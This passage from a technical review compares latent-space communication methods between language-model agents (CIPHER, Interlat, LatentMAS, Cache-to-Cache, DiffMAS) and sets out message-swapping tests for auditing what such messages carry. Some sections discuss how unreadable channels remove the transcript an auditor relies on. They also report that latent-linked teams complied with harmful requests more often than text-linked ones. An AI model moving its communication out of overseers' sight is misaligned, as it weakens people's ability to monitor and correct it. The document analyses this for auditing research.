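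The receiver takes in these vectors after the question, in place of ordinary token embeddings. Pham and colleagues did no training, and the models only need to share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. An average of real embeddings stays within the region those embeddings span, so the receiver is less likely to get an input it can't process.

The method needs tuning, since at a temperature close to zero the message is the same as text. Pham and colleagues searched for the best temperatures for both CIPHER and ordinary text debates. CIPHER scored 0.5–5.0% higher than text across five reasoning tasks. They tested 200 questions from each of the larger datasets, so half a percentage point is one question. CIPHER saves little or no time, since the sender still runs its network once for every position.

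A gradient could pass through the weighted average, which resembles the soft training messages of Gumbel-softmax, but Pham and colleagues did not pass gradients through it. A person can read a message by looking up the token nearest to each vector. In the example above, this would probably return "9" and omit the "6".

### Interlat: the hidden states behind a plan

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, built a two-agent system called Interlat. The sender writes a plan for a task, and Interlat keeps the last layer's hidden state from just before each token, so a plan of 400 tokens gives 400 vectors. A small adapter rescales these vectors, and the receiver takes them as input in place of token embeddings, between two special markers.

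Du and colleagues then trained the receiver and the adapter with a loss that has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_S L_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{align}}.$$

- $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary error in predicting the next token of the correct response.
- $L_{\text{sep}}$ falls when the receiver's predictions with the right message differ from its predictions with a message from another task. Without this term, the receiver tended to ignore the message, as the listener did in the landmark task. In effect, the term trains positive listening directly.
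- $L_{\text{align}}$ keeps the receiver's predictions close to those of a model that reads the plan as text. This stops the receiver from lowering $L_{\text{sep}}$ by predicting odd words.

The receiver had difficulty learning to use hidden states. For about 2,000 training steps, its predictions were the same whether the message was right or wrong, and then they abruptly began to differ. To make training more stable, Du and colleagues replaced a random length of the beginning of each message with the plan's own token embeddings. The success rate on familiar tasks fell from 70.5% to 33.1% without this mixing, and to 4.1% without the adapter.

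The main test was ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. With receivers based on Qwen2.5-7B, Interlat succeeded on 70.5% of familiar tasks and 65.4% of new ones. A model of the same size that Du and colleagues fine-tuned on written plans reached 67.1% and 64.9%. Interlat's advantage was larger with a model of 0.5 billion parameters (57.5% against 50.8% on new tasks). On mathematics problems, the model trained on written plans did better overall (38.4% against 36.9%), though Interlat was slightly ahead on the hardest problems.

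At full length, Interlat doesn't save the sender any time, because the sender has to write the plan to produce the hidden states. Du and colleagues therefore trained a second sender that produces a few vectors without writing words, by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input for a fixed number of steps. They froze the receiver and let its error flow back through the vectors into the sender. This stage uses a differentiable channel, as DIAL does, but only the sender learns.

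The table gives success rates and the time it takes to generate one message.

| Message | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 70.5% | 65.4% | 9.19 s |
| 128 vectors, trained sender | 68.1% | 62.9% | 2.25 s |
| 8 vectors, trained sender | 66.4% | 60.5% | 0.20 s |
| 8 vectors, untrained sender | 64.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 s |
| None | 62.1% | 62.1% | – |

Du and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 24 times, from 9.19 to 0.39 seconds. In their table, the 0.39 seconds is for the untrained sender, whose messages made the receiver do worse on new tasks than it did with no message. The trained sender was even faster, and its eight vectors helped on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its success rate was also slightly below that of a receiver without messages, but by less than the variation between runs. With 128 vectors, the sender took about a quarter of the time and kept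 most of the gain on familiar tasks, but almost none on new ones.

### LatentMAS: a relay of KV caches

Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, needs no training. In its basic form, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. It takes its final hidden state $h$, multiplies it by a matrix $W_a$ and feeds the result back in as the next input. It repeats this some 40 to 80 times without producing a word.
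3. The system copies the keys and values that the planner stored at every layer, both for its prompt and for the latent steps, and places them in front of the critic's own cache. The critic can then attend to them as it would to text it had already read.
4. The critic and the refiner each do the same in turn, and the solver writes the answer in words.

The matrix is necessary because the network expects embeddings as inputs, and hidden states from the last layer have a different statistical pattern. A language model has one matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, that turns a final hidden state into scores for the tokens, and another, $W_{\text{in}}$, that holds the tokens' embeddings. Zou and colleagues set

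$$W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}\, W_{\text{in}},$$

where the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse. This is the linear map that comes closest, over the whole vocabulary, to turning each token's output vector into its input embedding. The system computes it once from the model's existing weights. In three tests, it raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points.

Other researchers have started to build on the relay. *SkillMem* (2026) uses it as its base system. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same arrangement of four agents. In this arrangement, the cache grows at every handover because each agent adds its own prompt and latent steps to what it receives.

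Zou and colleagues prove that the transfer is lossless, meaning that an agent computes the same output from the copied cache as it would from taking in the previous agent's vectors directly. The proof doesn't show that the agent uses everything in the cache.

On nine benchmarks of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, a chain of four LatentMAS agents was reportedly 2.8% more accurate on average than teams that exchange text. For three sizes of Qwen3, the average gain across the 24 individual comparisons is about 1.5 percentage points, with 18 gains, four losses and two ties, so the 2.8% may be a relative figure. The gain in accuracy is real but small, and the gain in efficiency is much larger. The chain used 70.8% fewer output tokens and answered four times as fast. In a second arrangement, in which several experts report to a summariser, LatentMAS used 83.7% fewer tokens and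 was 4.3 times as fast.

These savings are relative to a team that writes a lot. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, a single Qwen3-8B model was faster than either team:

| System | Accuracy | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 50.0% | 12,891 | 421 s |
| Text team | 53.3% | 38,596 | 2,808 s |
| LatentMAS | 56.7% | 8,953 | 688 s |

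LatentMAS needs no training, but the number of latent steps has to be tuned because accuracy generally rose with more steps up to 40–80, then levelled off or fell.

### Cache-to-Cache: translating between models

LatentMAS copies a cache between identical networks. If the networks differ, the receiver can't use the sender's keys and values as they are. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a translator for this case. Two different models, the Sharer and the Receiver, read the same question, and a network called a fuser combines their caches. For layer $n$ of the Receiver, the new cache is

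$$C_n^{\text{new}} = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\; C^{S}_{G(n)}\big),$$

where $C_n$ is the Receiver's own cache, $C^S_{G(n)}$ is the cache of the matching layer in the Sharer and $F_n$ is the fuser. The method matches the last layers of the two models first and works backwards. Where the models split words differently, it pairs each of the Receiver's tokens with the Sharer's token that covers most of the same characters. A gate in each layer can switch the added term off. Because the fuser only adds to the Receiver's cache, the Receiver keeps its own reading of the question.

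Fu and colleagues froze both models and trained the fuser on 500,000 samples of general text to reduce the Receiver's error in predicting the next token of each response. For a Receiver with about 600 million parameters, the fuser had 478 million, about 80% as many.

This method is faster than text communication mainly because the Sharer doesn't write a message. In one test, the Sharer needed 1.31 seconds to write an 80-token message, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. The whole exchange took 0.45 seconds with cache fusion and 1.60 seconds with text. Averaged over four sets of multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 3.1 to 5.4 points higher than with text, depending on the Sharer. Fu and colleagues report speed-ups over text of 1.5, 3.5 and 14.4 times for their three Sharers. The largest speed-up overstates the method's advantage, because that Sharer often ignored its instructions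 and took far too long to write its text messages.

The Receivers in the main tests were small and got only about 40–55% of the answers right. A fuser may also fail on tasks unlike its training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested Cache-to-Cache on AIME problems in *Learning to Communicate*. It solved none, while the same models working alone solved 43–50%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the fuser's training data, which contained mostly instruction-following examples rather than long chains of reasoning. Cache-to-Cache competes with their own method, so these may not be the best results it can achieve.

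### DiffMAS: training the relay end to end

Yu and colleagues' own method, DiffMAS (April 2026), trains a relay like the one in LatentMAS by passing gradients through the KV cache. It is a close modern relative of DIAL. The agents are again a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. They all run on the same frozen model with one shared LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights.

Each agent adds $T$ blocks of keys and values to a shared *trace* and never overwrites what is already there. After agent $j$, the trace is

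$$Z_{1:N_j} = \big[\, Z_{1:N_{j-1}}\,;\; Z^{(j)}_{1:T} \,\big], \qquad N_j = jT.$$

The solver reads the question $x$, its own instructions $p_K$ and the complete trace, and learns to predict a reference solution $y^*$ one token at a time. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta\big(y^* \mid x,\, p_K,\, Z_{1:N_K}\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adapter's weights. Because the trace consists of real numbers, the error can flow back through it into the steps at which the planner, critic and refiner computed their blocks. The adapter can therefore learn both to write useful blocks and to read them. DIAL computes its error from the reward that follows an action, whereas DiffMAS needs written solutions to imitate.

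#### The gradient proposition

Yu and colleagues compare the growing trace with a design in which every agent replaces a fixed-size message $h_j$ with a new one. Suppose that a small change in one message always produces a change in the next that is at most $\rho$ times as large, with $\rho < 1$. Then the gradient that reaches agent $j$ of $K$ satisfies

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j} \right\rVert \le \rho^{K-j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_K} \right\rVert .$$

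With four agents and $\rho = 0.5$, the first agent gets at most $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the gradient that reaches the last. For the trace, the corresponding bound has no such factor:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z^{(j)}_{1:T}} \right\rVert \le \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_{1:N_K}} \right\rVert .$$

The second inequality holds for any vector, since the norm of a part can't exceed the norm of the whole. It sets an upper limit on an early agent's gradient but no lower limit, so the gradient could still be close to zero if the solver attends little to that agent's blocks. The proposition therefore doesn't support Yu and colleagues' stronger claim that all the agents get a comparable signal. They acknowledge in the appendix that overwriting systems may not satisfy the assumption about $\rho$, and that gradients can shrink for other reasons.

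In one experiment, replacing any one agent's latent steps with zeros lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 70.0%. This fits the idea that all the agents matter equally, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each drop was just two problems. Removing the planner and the critic together also lowered the score by two problems.

#### Which agents the gradient reaches

The paper describes its training inconsistently. According to the caption of its overview figure, the earlier agents build the trace without gradient updates, and training changes only the final agent's adapter. But according to the method section, gradients flow through every agent.

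The rest of the paper suggests that the method section is more likely to be right than the caption. All the agents share one network and one adapter, so any update changes how every agent writes its blocks. The appendix on training describes gradients passing through the latent messages so that earlier agents learn what to encode, and the analysis of the results attributes DiffMAS's stability to this. If the caption were right, the channel would not be differentiable in the sense used here. The earlier agents would still change, but only as a side effect of training the solver.

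#### What the training achieved

The table gives accuracy with Qwen3-8B. The fine-tuned text team had the same training examples and settings as DiffMAS but exchanged words.

| Benchmark | Text team | Text team, fine-tuned | LatentMAS | DiffMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 76.7% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4% | 53.5% | 45.5% | 60.1% |
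| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 84.2% | 81.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

The paper's headline result is that DiffMAS solved 23 of 30 problems (76.7%) on AIME 2024, against 15 (50.0%) for text and 17 (56.7%) for the untrained latent relay. But the fine-tuned text team also solved 23, so on this benchmark the training explains the whole gain over text and the latent channel adds nothing. On AIME 2025, DiffMAS solved two more problems than the fine-tuned text team.

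DiffMAS's score also varied with the number of latent steps: 76.7% with ten, 63.3% with 40, 73.3% with 100 and 63.3% with 200. Yu and colleagues conclude that a short message is enough and that longer ones add noise. But the scores don't fall steadily as steps increase, with 30 problems the differences could equally be due to chance, and the main reported score comes from the best setting they tried.

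The evidence for the channel is better on GPQA-Diamond, where DiffMAS with Qwen3-8B beat the fine-tuned text team by 6.6 points. But the Qwen3-8B result is unusual. DiffMAS beat the ordinary text team by 16.7 points with this model but by only 1.0 to 1.5 points with the four other models tested, and it scored higher with Qwen3-8B than with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, DiffMAS did better than fine-tuned text but no better than LatentMAS, which had no training.

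For mathematics and science, Yu and colleagues trained on 210 problems in a single pass and combined 64 small batches into each update, so they made at most four updates. The agents seem unlikely to have learned much of a new protocol in four small updates. The text team gained as much on AIME 2024, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from a change in how the solver writes its answers. However, one control suggests that the trace itself also matters. When each agent produced its blocks without seeing the earlier ones, accuracy after training was 60.0% on AIME 2024 and 48.4% on GPQA-Diamond, well below DiffMAS.

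Whether any of these systems' gains come from what the messages contain is a separate question, which takes experiments that change the messages.

### Matching models, training data and the missing transcript

Each of these systems restricts the designer in some way, and all but one leave an auditor little to read between the question and the answer.

| System | Models that can communicate | What designers train | Text between agents |
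|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Those with the same tokenizer | Nothing | Only by approximate lookup |
| Interlat | Different ones, after training | Receiver and adapter, then a sender for short messages | The written plan at full length, none when compressed |
| LatentMAS | Copies of one model | Nothing | None |
| Cache-to-Cache | Different ones, with a fuser for each pair | The fuser, on 500,000 samples | None |
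| DiffMAS | Copies of one model | A shared adapter, on 50 to 700 examples for each type of task | None |

Two models may be unable to use each other's states even when the shapes match. Liu points out that vectors of the same length can encode different features, for example after one copy of a model has been fine-tuned further. Keys also depend on a token's position in the text, so a cache that starts at the wrong position can mislead the receiver. Training can bridge such differences. Interlat's LLaMA receiver did as well with hidden states from Qwen as with those from its own family. But a new pair of models may need new training. Connecting ten models through Cache-to-Cache, each with every other in both directions, would take 90 fusers. Fu and colleagues describe scaling beyond pairs as an open problem.

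None of the methods works with a model available only through a company's interface, because the interface doesn't expose the model's internal states. Text works across companies and models without any preparation.

A KV cache is also large. Liu gives a condition for when sending one is worthwhile:

$$t_{\text{saved}} > t_{\text{setup}} + \frac{S}{B} + t_{\text{align}} + t_{\text{inject}},$$

where $S$ is the size of the message and $B$ the speed of the connection. The other terms are the time saved on writing and reading text, and the time needed to set up the transfer, adapt the cache and insert it. As an illustration, take a model with 36 layers that stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, at 16 bits, for every position in every layer. This makes 1.2 million bits per position. A cache of 1,000 positions takes about 1.2 seconds to cross a network at one gigabit per second. If it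 replaces a message of 500 tokens that the sender would have written at 20 milliseconds each, it saves ten seconds. If it replaces a message of 40 tokens, it saves only 0.8 seconds, and text is faster. Between chips in one machine the transfer time is usually negligible.

The biggest problem for an auditor is the missing transcript. If the planner in a LatentMAS team settles on 40 parts when the job needs 60, the log contains the question and the solver's final answer but no text showing where the error began. Uncompressed Interlat is the exception, because the sender writes its plan in words and an operator can store them, although the receiver never reads that text. Du and colleagues acknowledge that latent messages make debugging and monitoring harder, while Fu and colleagues list the absence of explicit text as a possible privacy benefit.

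Replacing text with latent links can also change how a team behaves. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that teams connected by latent links complied with harmful requests more often than the same teams communicating in text, even though the researchers trained only the links, and only on harmless data.

Liu recommends text wherever people need to review the messages or different organisations have to work together. Where speed matters too, Liu suggests a hybrid in which the sender attaches a short readable statement to each latent message. Any change to the vectors has to be detectable, and the statement has to match what the vectors convey. Cryptography can detect changes to the vectors, but it can't establish that the statement is true.

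## Testing what a continuous message contributes

People can't read a KV cache, but anyone who runs the receiver can replace the cache with another and see how the receiver responds. If the answers are just as good when the planner's cache comes from a different question, the receiver did not need anything the planner had worked out about the current question. Lowe and colleagues tested invented symbols in a similar way in 2019, and several groups have since done the same with messages between language models.

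### What to put in place of the message

The tester keeps the receiver's network, prompt and settings the same and changes only the message, just before it reaches the receiver. Comparing each replacement with the true message tests something different.

| What the receiver gets instead | What the comparison with the true message measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | What the whole channel adds or costs |
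| The message from another question | The value of having the message that belongs to this question |
| A message that the receiver generates itself, with the same amount of computation | The value of having a separate sender |
| Zeros in the same shape | The value of the numbers in the message, plus any damage that the zeros do |
| Random numbers with the same mean and spread | Whether the receiver's computation depends on the message at all |

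Swapping caches between questions is the most informative test. In a batch of 20 questions, the tester can reassign the caches so that each question gets one made for another question. The matched and swapped conditions then use the same 20 caches and differ only in the pairing, so malformed input cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

A network may fail on zeros or noise only because they are unfamiliar. In one of the tests described below, a Mistral model solved 79% of maths problems with the true cache, 1% with zeros and 80% with caches from other problems.

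### Splitting the gain

Let $A$ be the receiver's accuracy in each condition. Adding and subtracting the accuracy with another question's message gives

$$A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{none}})}_{\text{any well-formed message}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{other}})}_{\text{the right message}}.$$

In any system, subtraction can split the gain from a message into the part that comes from having some message and the part that comes from having the right one. If a receiver gets 60 of 100 questions right with no message, 68 with another question's message and 70 with the right message, those parts are eight points and two points.

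A message about the wrong question can still help the receiver. A relayed cache usually includes the sender's instructions, which are the same for every question and may lead the receiver to answer in the expected format. A trained adapter may improve the receiver whatever message passes through it. A wrong message can also hurt the receiver, which makes the second term larger even if the right message is of little use. The second term is therefore easiest to interpret next to the receiver's score without any message.

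### Zhang and Emu: opposite effects behind one score

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied this split to LatentMAS, in which copies of one model pass on their KV caches. They used two sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks: GSM8K (school maths), MATH-500 (competition maths) and ARC-Challenge (school science). For each question they tried four messages of about the same length from other questions and averaged the results. The table gives effects in percentage points.

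| Benchmark and model | Questions × runs | Total effect | Any message | Right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

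A message about the wrong problem lowered the 4B model's score by 6 points, and the right message recovered 5 of them. The total in the first row is close to zero because these two effects nearly cancel, but the 95% interval of each excludes zero. With the 8B model both effects change sign, but Zhang and Emu claim a clear effect only for the smaller model, and the 8B figures come from 60 questions.

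On MATH-500, the 4B model kept more than half of its 15-point gain when the message came from another problem. An estimated 6.67 points, or four problems out of 60 in a single run, depended on receiving the right message. The 95% interval for this estimate is 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the right message could account for almost none of the gain or most of it. For the 8B model, the corresponding interval includes zero.

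Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write its own latent message. On GSM8K with the 4B model, the receiver scored 2.00 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, although the interval includes zero. The right content helped there, but a separate agent may not have been necessary to produce it. On MATH-500 with the 8B model, the receiver scored 10.00 points higher with the sender's message than with its own (interval 2.50 to 20.00), and also 10.00 points higher than with no message. Its own message about the right problem therefore gained nothing, while messages about the wrong problems gained 8 points. This pattern has no obvious explanation, and with 40 problems it may be chance.

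### Facts that only the sender has

If a test finds no benefit from the right message, the channel may not carry content, or the receiver may not need any because it reads the same question as the sender and can solve it alone. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separated these explanations with a task that the receiver cannot solve alone.

The sender sees four lines, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up word, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver sees one of the words and must choose which of four names goes with it. The researchers generate new strings for each test, so no model can have memorised them. The extra control is a cache from a sender that read a list in the same format but without the answer.

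With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With caches from the irrelevant lists, it got 23–25% right, about the same as guessing. With another question's cache, it got only 11% right because it followed the wrong list. It gave the answer that would have been correct for the other question in 64–65% of cases, compared with 21–23% with irrelevant lists. The result held for Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters and for phi-4, while Mistral-Nemo got 84–86% right. The result also held on Qwen3-8B when the researchers wrote the facts as short paragraphs.

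They then put the list in the receiver's prompt as well. The receiver again answered everything correctly, whether the cache came from the right question or another one. This fits the idea that content matters only when the receiver lacks it, though a receiver that already scores 100% has no room to improve. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) likewise found that removing parts of a cache did more harm when the receiver could not see the question.

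### Showing that two caches work equally well

On ordinary benchmarks the receiver sees the whole question. Cheng and colleagues wanted to show that the right cache and a mismatched one then work about equally well. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it only tests whether the data rule out a difference of zero, and they may fail to do so because the sample is too small.

An equivalence test starts from a margin, the largest difference that the researchers would still call negligible. The caches count as equivalent only if the data rule out both that the right cache is worse by more than the margin and that it is better by more than the margin. In practice, the 90% interval for the difference has to lie inside the margin. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the difference was 0.40 points with an interval from −1.34 to 2.14, which fits within ±2.8.

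Cheng and colleagues chose a margin of 2.8 points because Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS beats text teams by 2.8% on average. Before seeing the results, they fixed this margin and the design of 500 questions per benchmark and five runs. The table includes the receiver's accuracy without any cache, which allows the same split as before.

| Model and benchmark | Receiver alone | Right cache | Mismatched cache | Any cache, in points | Right cache, in points (90% interval) |
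|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 92.4% | 90.8% | 89.2% | −3.1 | +1.5 (1.1 to 2.0) |
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6% | 88.3% | 88.1% | −7.6 | +0.2 (−1.2 to 1.6) |
| 8B, GSM8K | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% | +0.6 | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.0) |
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.0% | +0.3 | −0.4 (−1.1 to 0.4) |
| 8B, MedQA | 64.2% | 75.2% | 74.8% | +10.6 | +0.4 (−1.3 to 2.1) |

All five pass, as do GSM8K and ARC-Challenge with a 14B model. The right cache had a detectable advantage only in the first row. Mistral-Nemo's two intervals also lie inside the margin, but neither result passed after the researchers corrected for running several tests (p = 0.067, limit 0.05). For that model, they report no detected advantage and no proof of equivalence.

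The margin is wide, since LatentMAS's average gain over text with Qwen3 was closer to 1.5 points. Only four of the seven Qwen3 results would pass with a margin of ±1.5, and only two with ±1. There is therefore strong evidence that the right cache adds less than LatentMAS's headline gain, but weaker evidence that it adds nothing.

The intervals are also narrow partly because each run used the same 500 questions and only the receiver's random sampling changed. When Cheng and colleagues resampled the questions too, the intervals grew, but the Qwen3 intervals stayed within 2.8 points. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, so the models may have memorised them, which would make the sender less necessary. On 500 GSM8K test questions, the 8B model scored 0.64 points lower with the right cache than with a mismatched one, so memorisation probably doesn't explain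 the result.

The two studies agree more than their headline claims suggest. On GSM8K with the 4B model, both found that a cache from another question lowers accuracy and that the correct cache recovers some of the loss. The recovery was 1.5 points in Cheng and colleagues' study, which had 2,500 answers per condition, and 5.2 points in Zhang and Emu's, which had 300. With the 8B model, the larger study found no difference, while the smaller one found a difference of −2.3 points. The studies used different question sets and settings, but the larger samples deserve more weight.

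### Where MedQA's gain came from

MedQA shows how misleading a test with zeros can be. Replacing the cache with zeros cost 14.7 points, which looks like proof that the receiver relies on what the sender worked out. Replacing it with another question's cache cost 0.4. Cheng and colleagues divide the 14.7 points into three parts:

- 3.7 points are damage from the zeros, because the receiver did better with no cache at all.
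- 10.6 points are the benefit of any well-formed cache.
- 0.4 points depend on having the right one.

Much of the middle part may be due to format. Without a cache, the scoring program could not read 554 of the receiver's 2,500 answers and marked them wrong. With the true cache, this happened 34 times. Among the readable answers, the receiver was right 82% of the time alone and 76% with the cache. The cache did not necessarily make the reasoning worse, because the unreadable answers may have come from the harder questions. A clearer instruction about the format might have produced much of the same gain.

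### Three channels on one task

Cheng and colleagues also tested Cache-to-Cache and KVComm on the made-up names. KVComm copies only selected layers of the cache, in this case 11 of 36. Qwen3-8B was the receiver each time, and the table gives its accuracy over three runs of 500 questions.

| Channel | Right cache | Another question's cache | Irrelevant list | Zeros | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
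| LatentMAS | 100% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 1.8% | 100% |
| KVComm | 31.6% | 22.6% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 99.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 6.0% | 99.8% |

KVComm passed on some of the facts. The right cache did better than every control in every run, but its advantage of about 9 points over a mismatched cache is roughly a tenth of LatentMAS's. The researchers had chosen the 11 layers using examples of the same task, which should have favoured KVComm. Cache-to-Cache passed on nothing detectable, even when the task was written in prose. Its 17-point advantage over zeros shows only that the receiver performs better with a normal cache than with an empty one. A latent channel can therefore fail to pass on information even when the receiver's task depends on it.

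This doesn't show that Cache-to-Cache is useless. Its fuser was trained on pairs of models that read the same text, so private facts are probably outside what it learned to translate, and Cheng and colleagues tested only one released pair of models. But *Draft-KV* reports a similar result on the kind of question the fuser was built for. With two small models, communication raised the receiver's accuracy by 12.3 to 15.4 points on three benchmarks, and swapping in another question's message changed accuracy by less than half a point. For the fusers that *Draft-KV* trained itself, 13 of 20 intervals for the effect of the right message included zero, and the other seven effects were within a few points of zero.

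The same paper tested LatentMAS with the 4B model on ARC-Challenge. The cache raised accuracy by 4.9 points, but it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Cheng and colleagues' test, so the total effect evidently depends heavily on the set-up. The part of the effect that depends on the right message was small in both tests, at 0.6 and 0.2 points.

### Channels trained to carry content

A channel can pass this test if its designers train it for that purpose. In Draft-KV, the sender drafts an answer, and the receiver gets the keys and values from the draft instead of those from the question. A 0.5B receiver answered 37.5% of general-knowledge questions correctly alone and 78.0% with messages from an 8B model. Its accuracy fell to 36.4% when it received another question's message. With a 1.7B sender, sending the question's keys and values instead of the draft's cut the advantage of the right message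 from 28 points to 0.1.

The receiver had already read the question, so another model's encoding of it probably added little, but the receiver could not produce a stronger model's draft answer. A receiver may therefore need a message either because it lacks facts or because it is the weaker model. The useful content here was largely the sender's answer, and the 8B model alone scored 75.0%.

A mismatch test provides weaker evidence when training has optimised for it directly, as Du and colleagues did with Interlat. On familiar household tasks, a message from another task cut the 7B receiver's success rate from 70.5% to 61.4%, about the same rate as with no message. On new tasks, random vectors with the same overall statistics did almost as well as the right message (64.9% against 65.4%), so the message's content added very little there.

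The wrong message can also do so much harm that the comparison flatters the right one. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, studied models that start from masked text and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. While revising, the agents exchange four vectors of 128 numbers. In one test, each of two agents held one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver got 72.6% right without a message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with the wrong one. The right message is worth 34.0 points by the mismatch test, with a 95% interval from 30.7 to 37.2, but the channel added only 8.2:

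$$8.2 = -25.8 + 34.0.$$

The 34 points show that the receiver depends on the content of the message, but they overstate how much the message helps. In Draft-KV, the wrong message did little harm (1.4 points on average) when both models saw the same question, so nearly all of the difference was real benefit.

### What the test can tell an auditor

Swapping messages can show that the receiver uses their content, but not what that content is. Gazzaev and colleagues came closest to identifying the content without decoding anything. In their task, one agent held a table of codes and the other had to report one of them. When the researchers changed that code in the first agent's table, the second agent's answer changed to the new code every time. This verifies one fact in the message, just as replacing "blue" with "red" does in the landmark task. However, the auditor has to be able to change what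 the sender knows, and learns only about the facts they think to change.

The choice of outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of replacement message. Suppose a planner's cache makes the solver prefer one of two suppliers, and both deliver on time. The score is the same with either supplier, so a test based on scores would show no effect from the cache's content. Zhang and Emu therefore also compared the probabilities that the receiver assigned to its first token under different messages. Some messages changed these probabilities a great deal without improving accuracy, and others improved accuracy while hardly changing them. An auditor interested in influence should look at everything the receiver does.

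Averages also hide rare events. If one message in 1,000 led the receiver to a harmful decision, average accuracy would change by at most 0.1 percentage points, much less than every margin in these studies. To check a particular decision, an auditor can rerun the receiver several times with the original message and with replacements, if the operator has stored the message and the receiver's full context.

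### Whether unreadable messages earn their keep

Designers often justify latent messages by citing better scores on benchmarks where every agent sees the whole question. The replacement tests undermine that argument for LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache, because most of any gain remains when the message is replaced with one from another question. In four of the five cases in Cheng and colleagues' table, the receiver alone scored within a point of the relay or higher. In those cases a single model would also be faster and would leave no unreadable messages to audit.

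The case for continuous messages is stronger when agents hold different information, but they still need to be compared with readable ones. Draft-KV split the evidence for a question between two models and beat a text version of the same draft in all 14 comparisons, by 6.4 points on average. In six of the 14, however, the receiver did better alone. The text version also sent the sender's draft rather than its evidence. Gazzaev and colleagues did not compare their channel with text. In the test with made-up names, receivers that got the facts as text answered almost every question correctly. LatentMAS matched that with most models but fell about 15 points short with Mistral-Nemo.

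## Reading continuous messages and building readable ones

The replacement tests don't show what a message contains. To find out, some researchers leave the channel as it is and read the messages afterwards, using a translation or a trained reader. Others redesign the channel so that part of each message consists of words, or of numbers attached to words.

### Translating a vector by the belief it causes

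*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) treats agents' vectors as a foreign language. The agents learn to exchange vectors of 64 numbers through a differentiable channel, much as agents do in DIAL and CommNet. In one game, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. The cars might report their exact positions at every step or only announce when they enter a junction, and an observer can't tell from the vectors which they are doing.

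Translation software usually learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and no such pairs exist for these vectors. Matching each vector with what people say in the same situation is unreliable, because people and agents may choose to report different things. Andreas and colleagues instead compare what a listener can infer from each message. They define the meaning of a message $z$ as the listener's belief about the speaker's situation after receiving it:

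$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \propto p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b).$$

Here $x_a$ is what the speaker sees and $x_b$ is what the listener sees. For a vector, $p(z \mid x_a)$ comes from a model of the agent. For a phrase, it comes from a model of what people said in recorded games. The translation of $z$ is the phrase $z'$ with the smallest value of

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', x_b)\big) \big],$$

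where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two beliefs are and is zero if they are identical. The average covers the situations in which speakers would use both messages.

A constructed example based on the landmark task shows how this differs from matching by situation. The target is equally likely to be red, green or blue. An agent sends a certain vector 90% of the time when the target is blue, 10% of the time when it is green, and never when it is red. People say "go" 60% of the time whatever the target is. They say "blue" 30% of the time when the target is blue and 3% of the time when it is green, and they say "not red" 10% of the time in both cases.

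| Phrase | How often people say it when the agent would send the vector | Belief it causes (blue / green / red) | Distance from the vector's belief (90 / 10 / 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "go" | 60% | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.77 |
| "blue" | 27% | 91 / 9 / 0 | 0.0005 |
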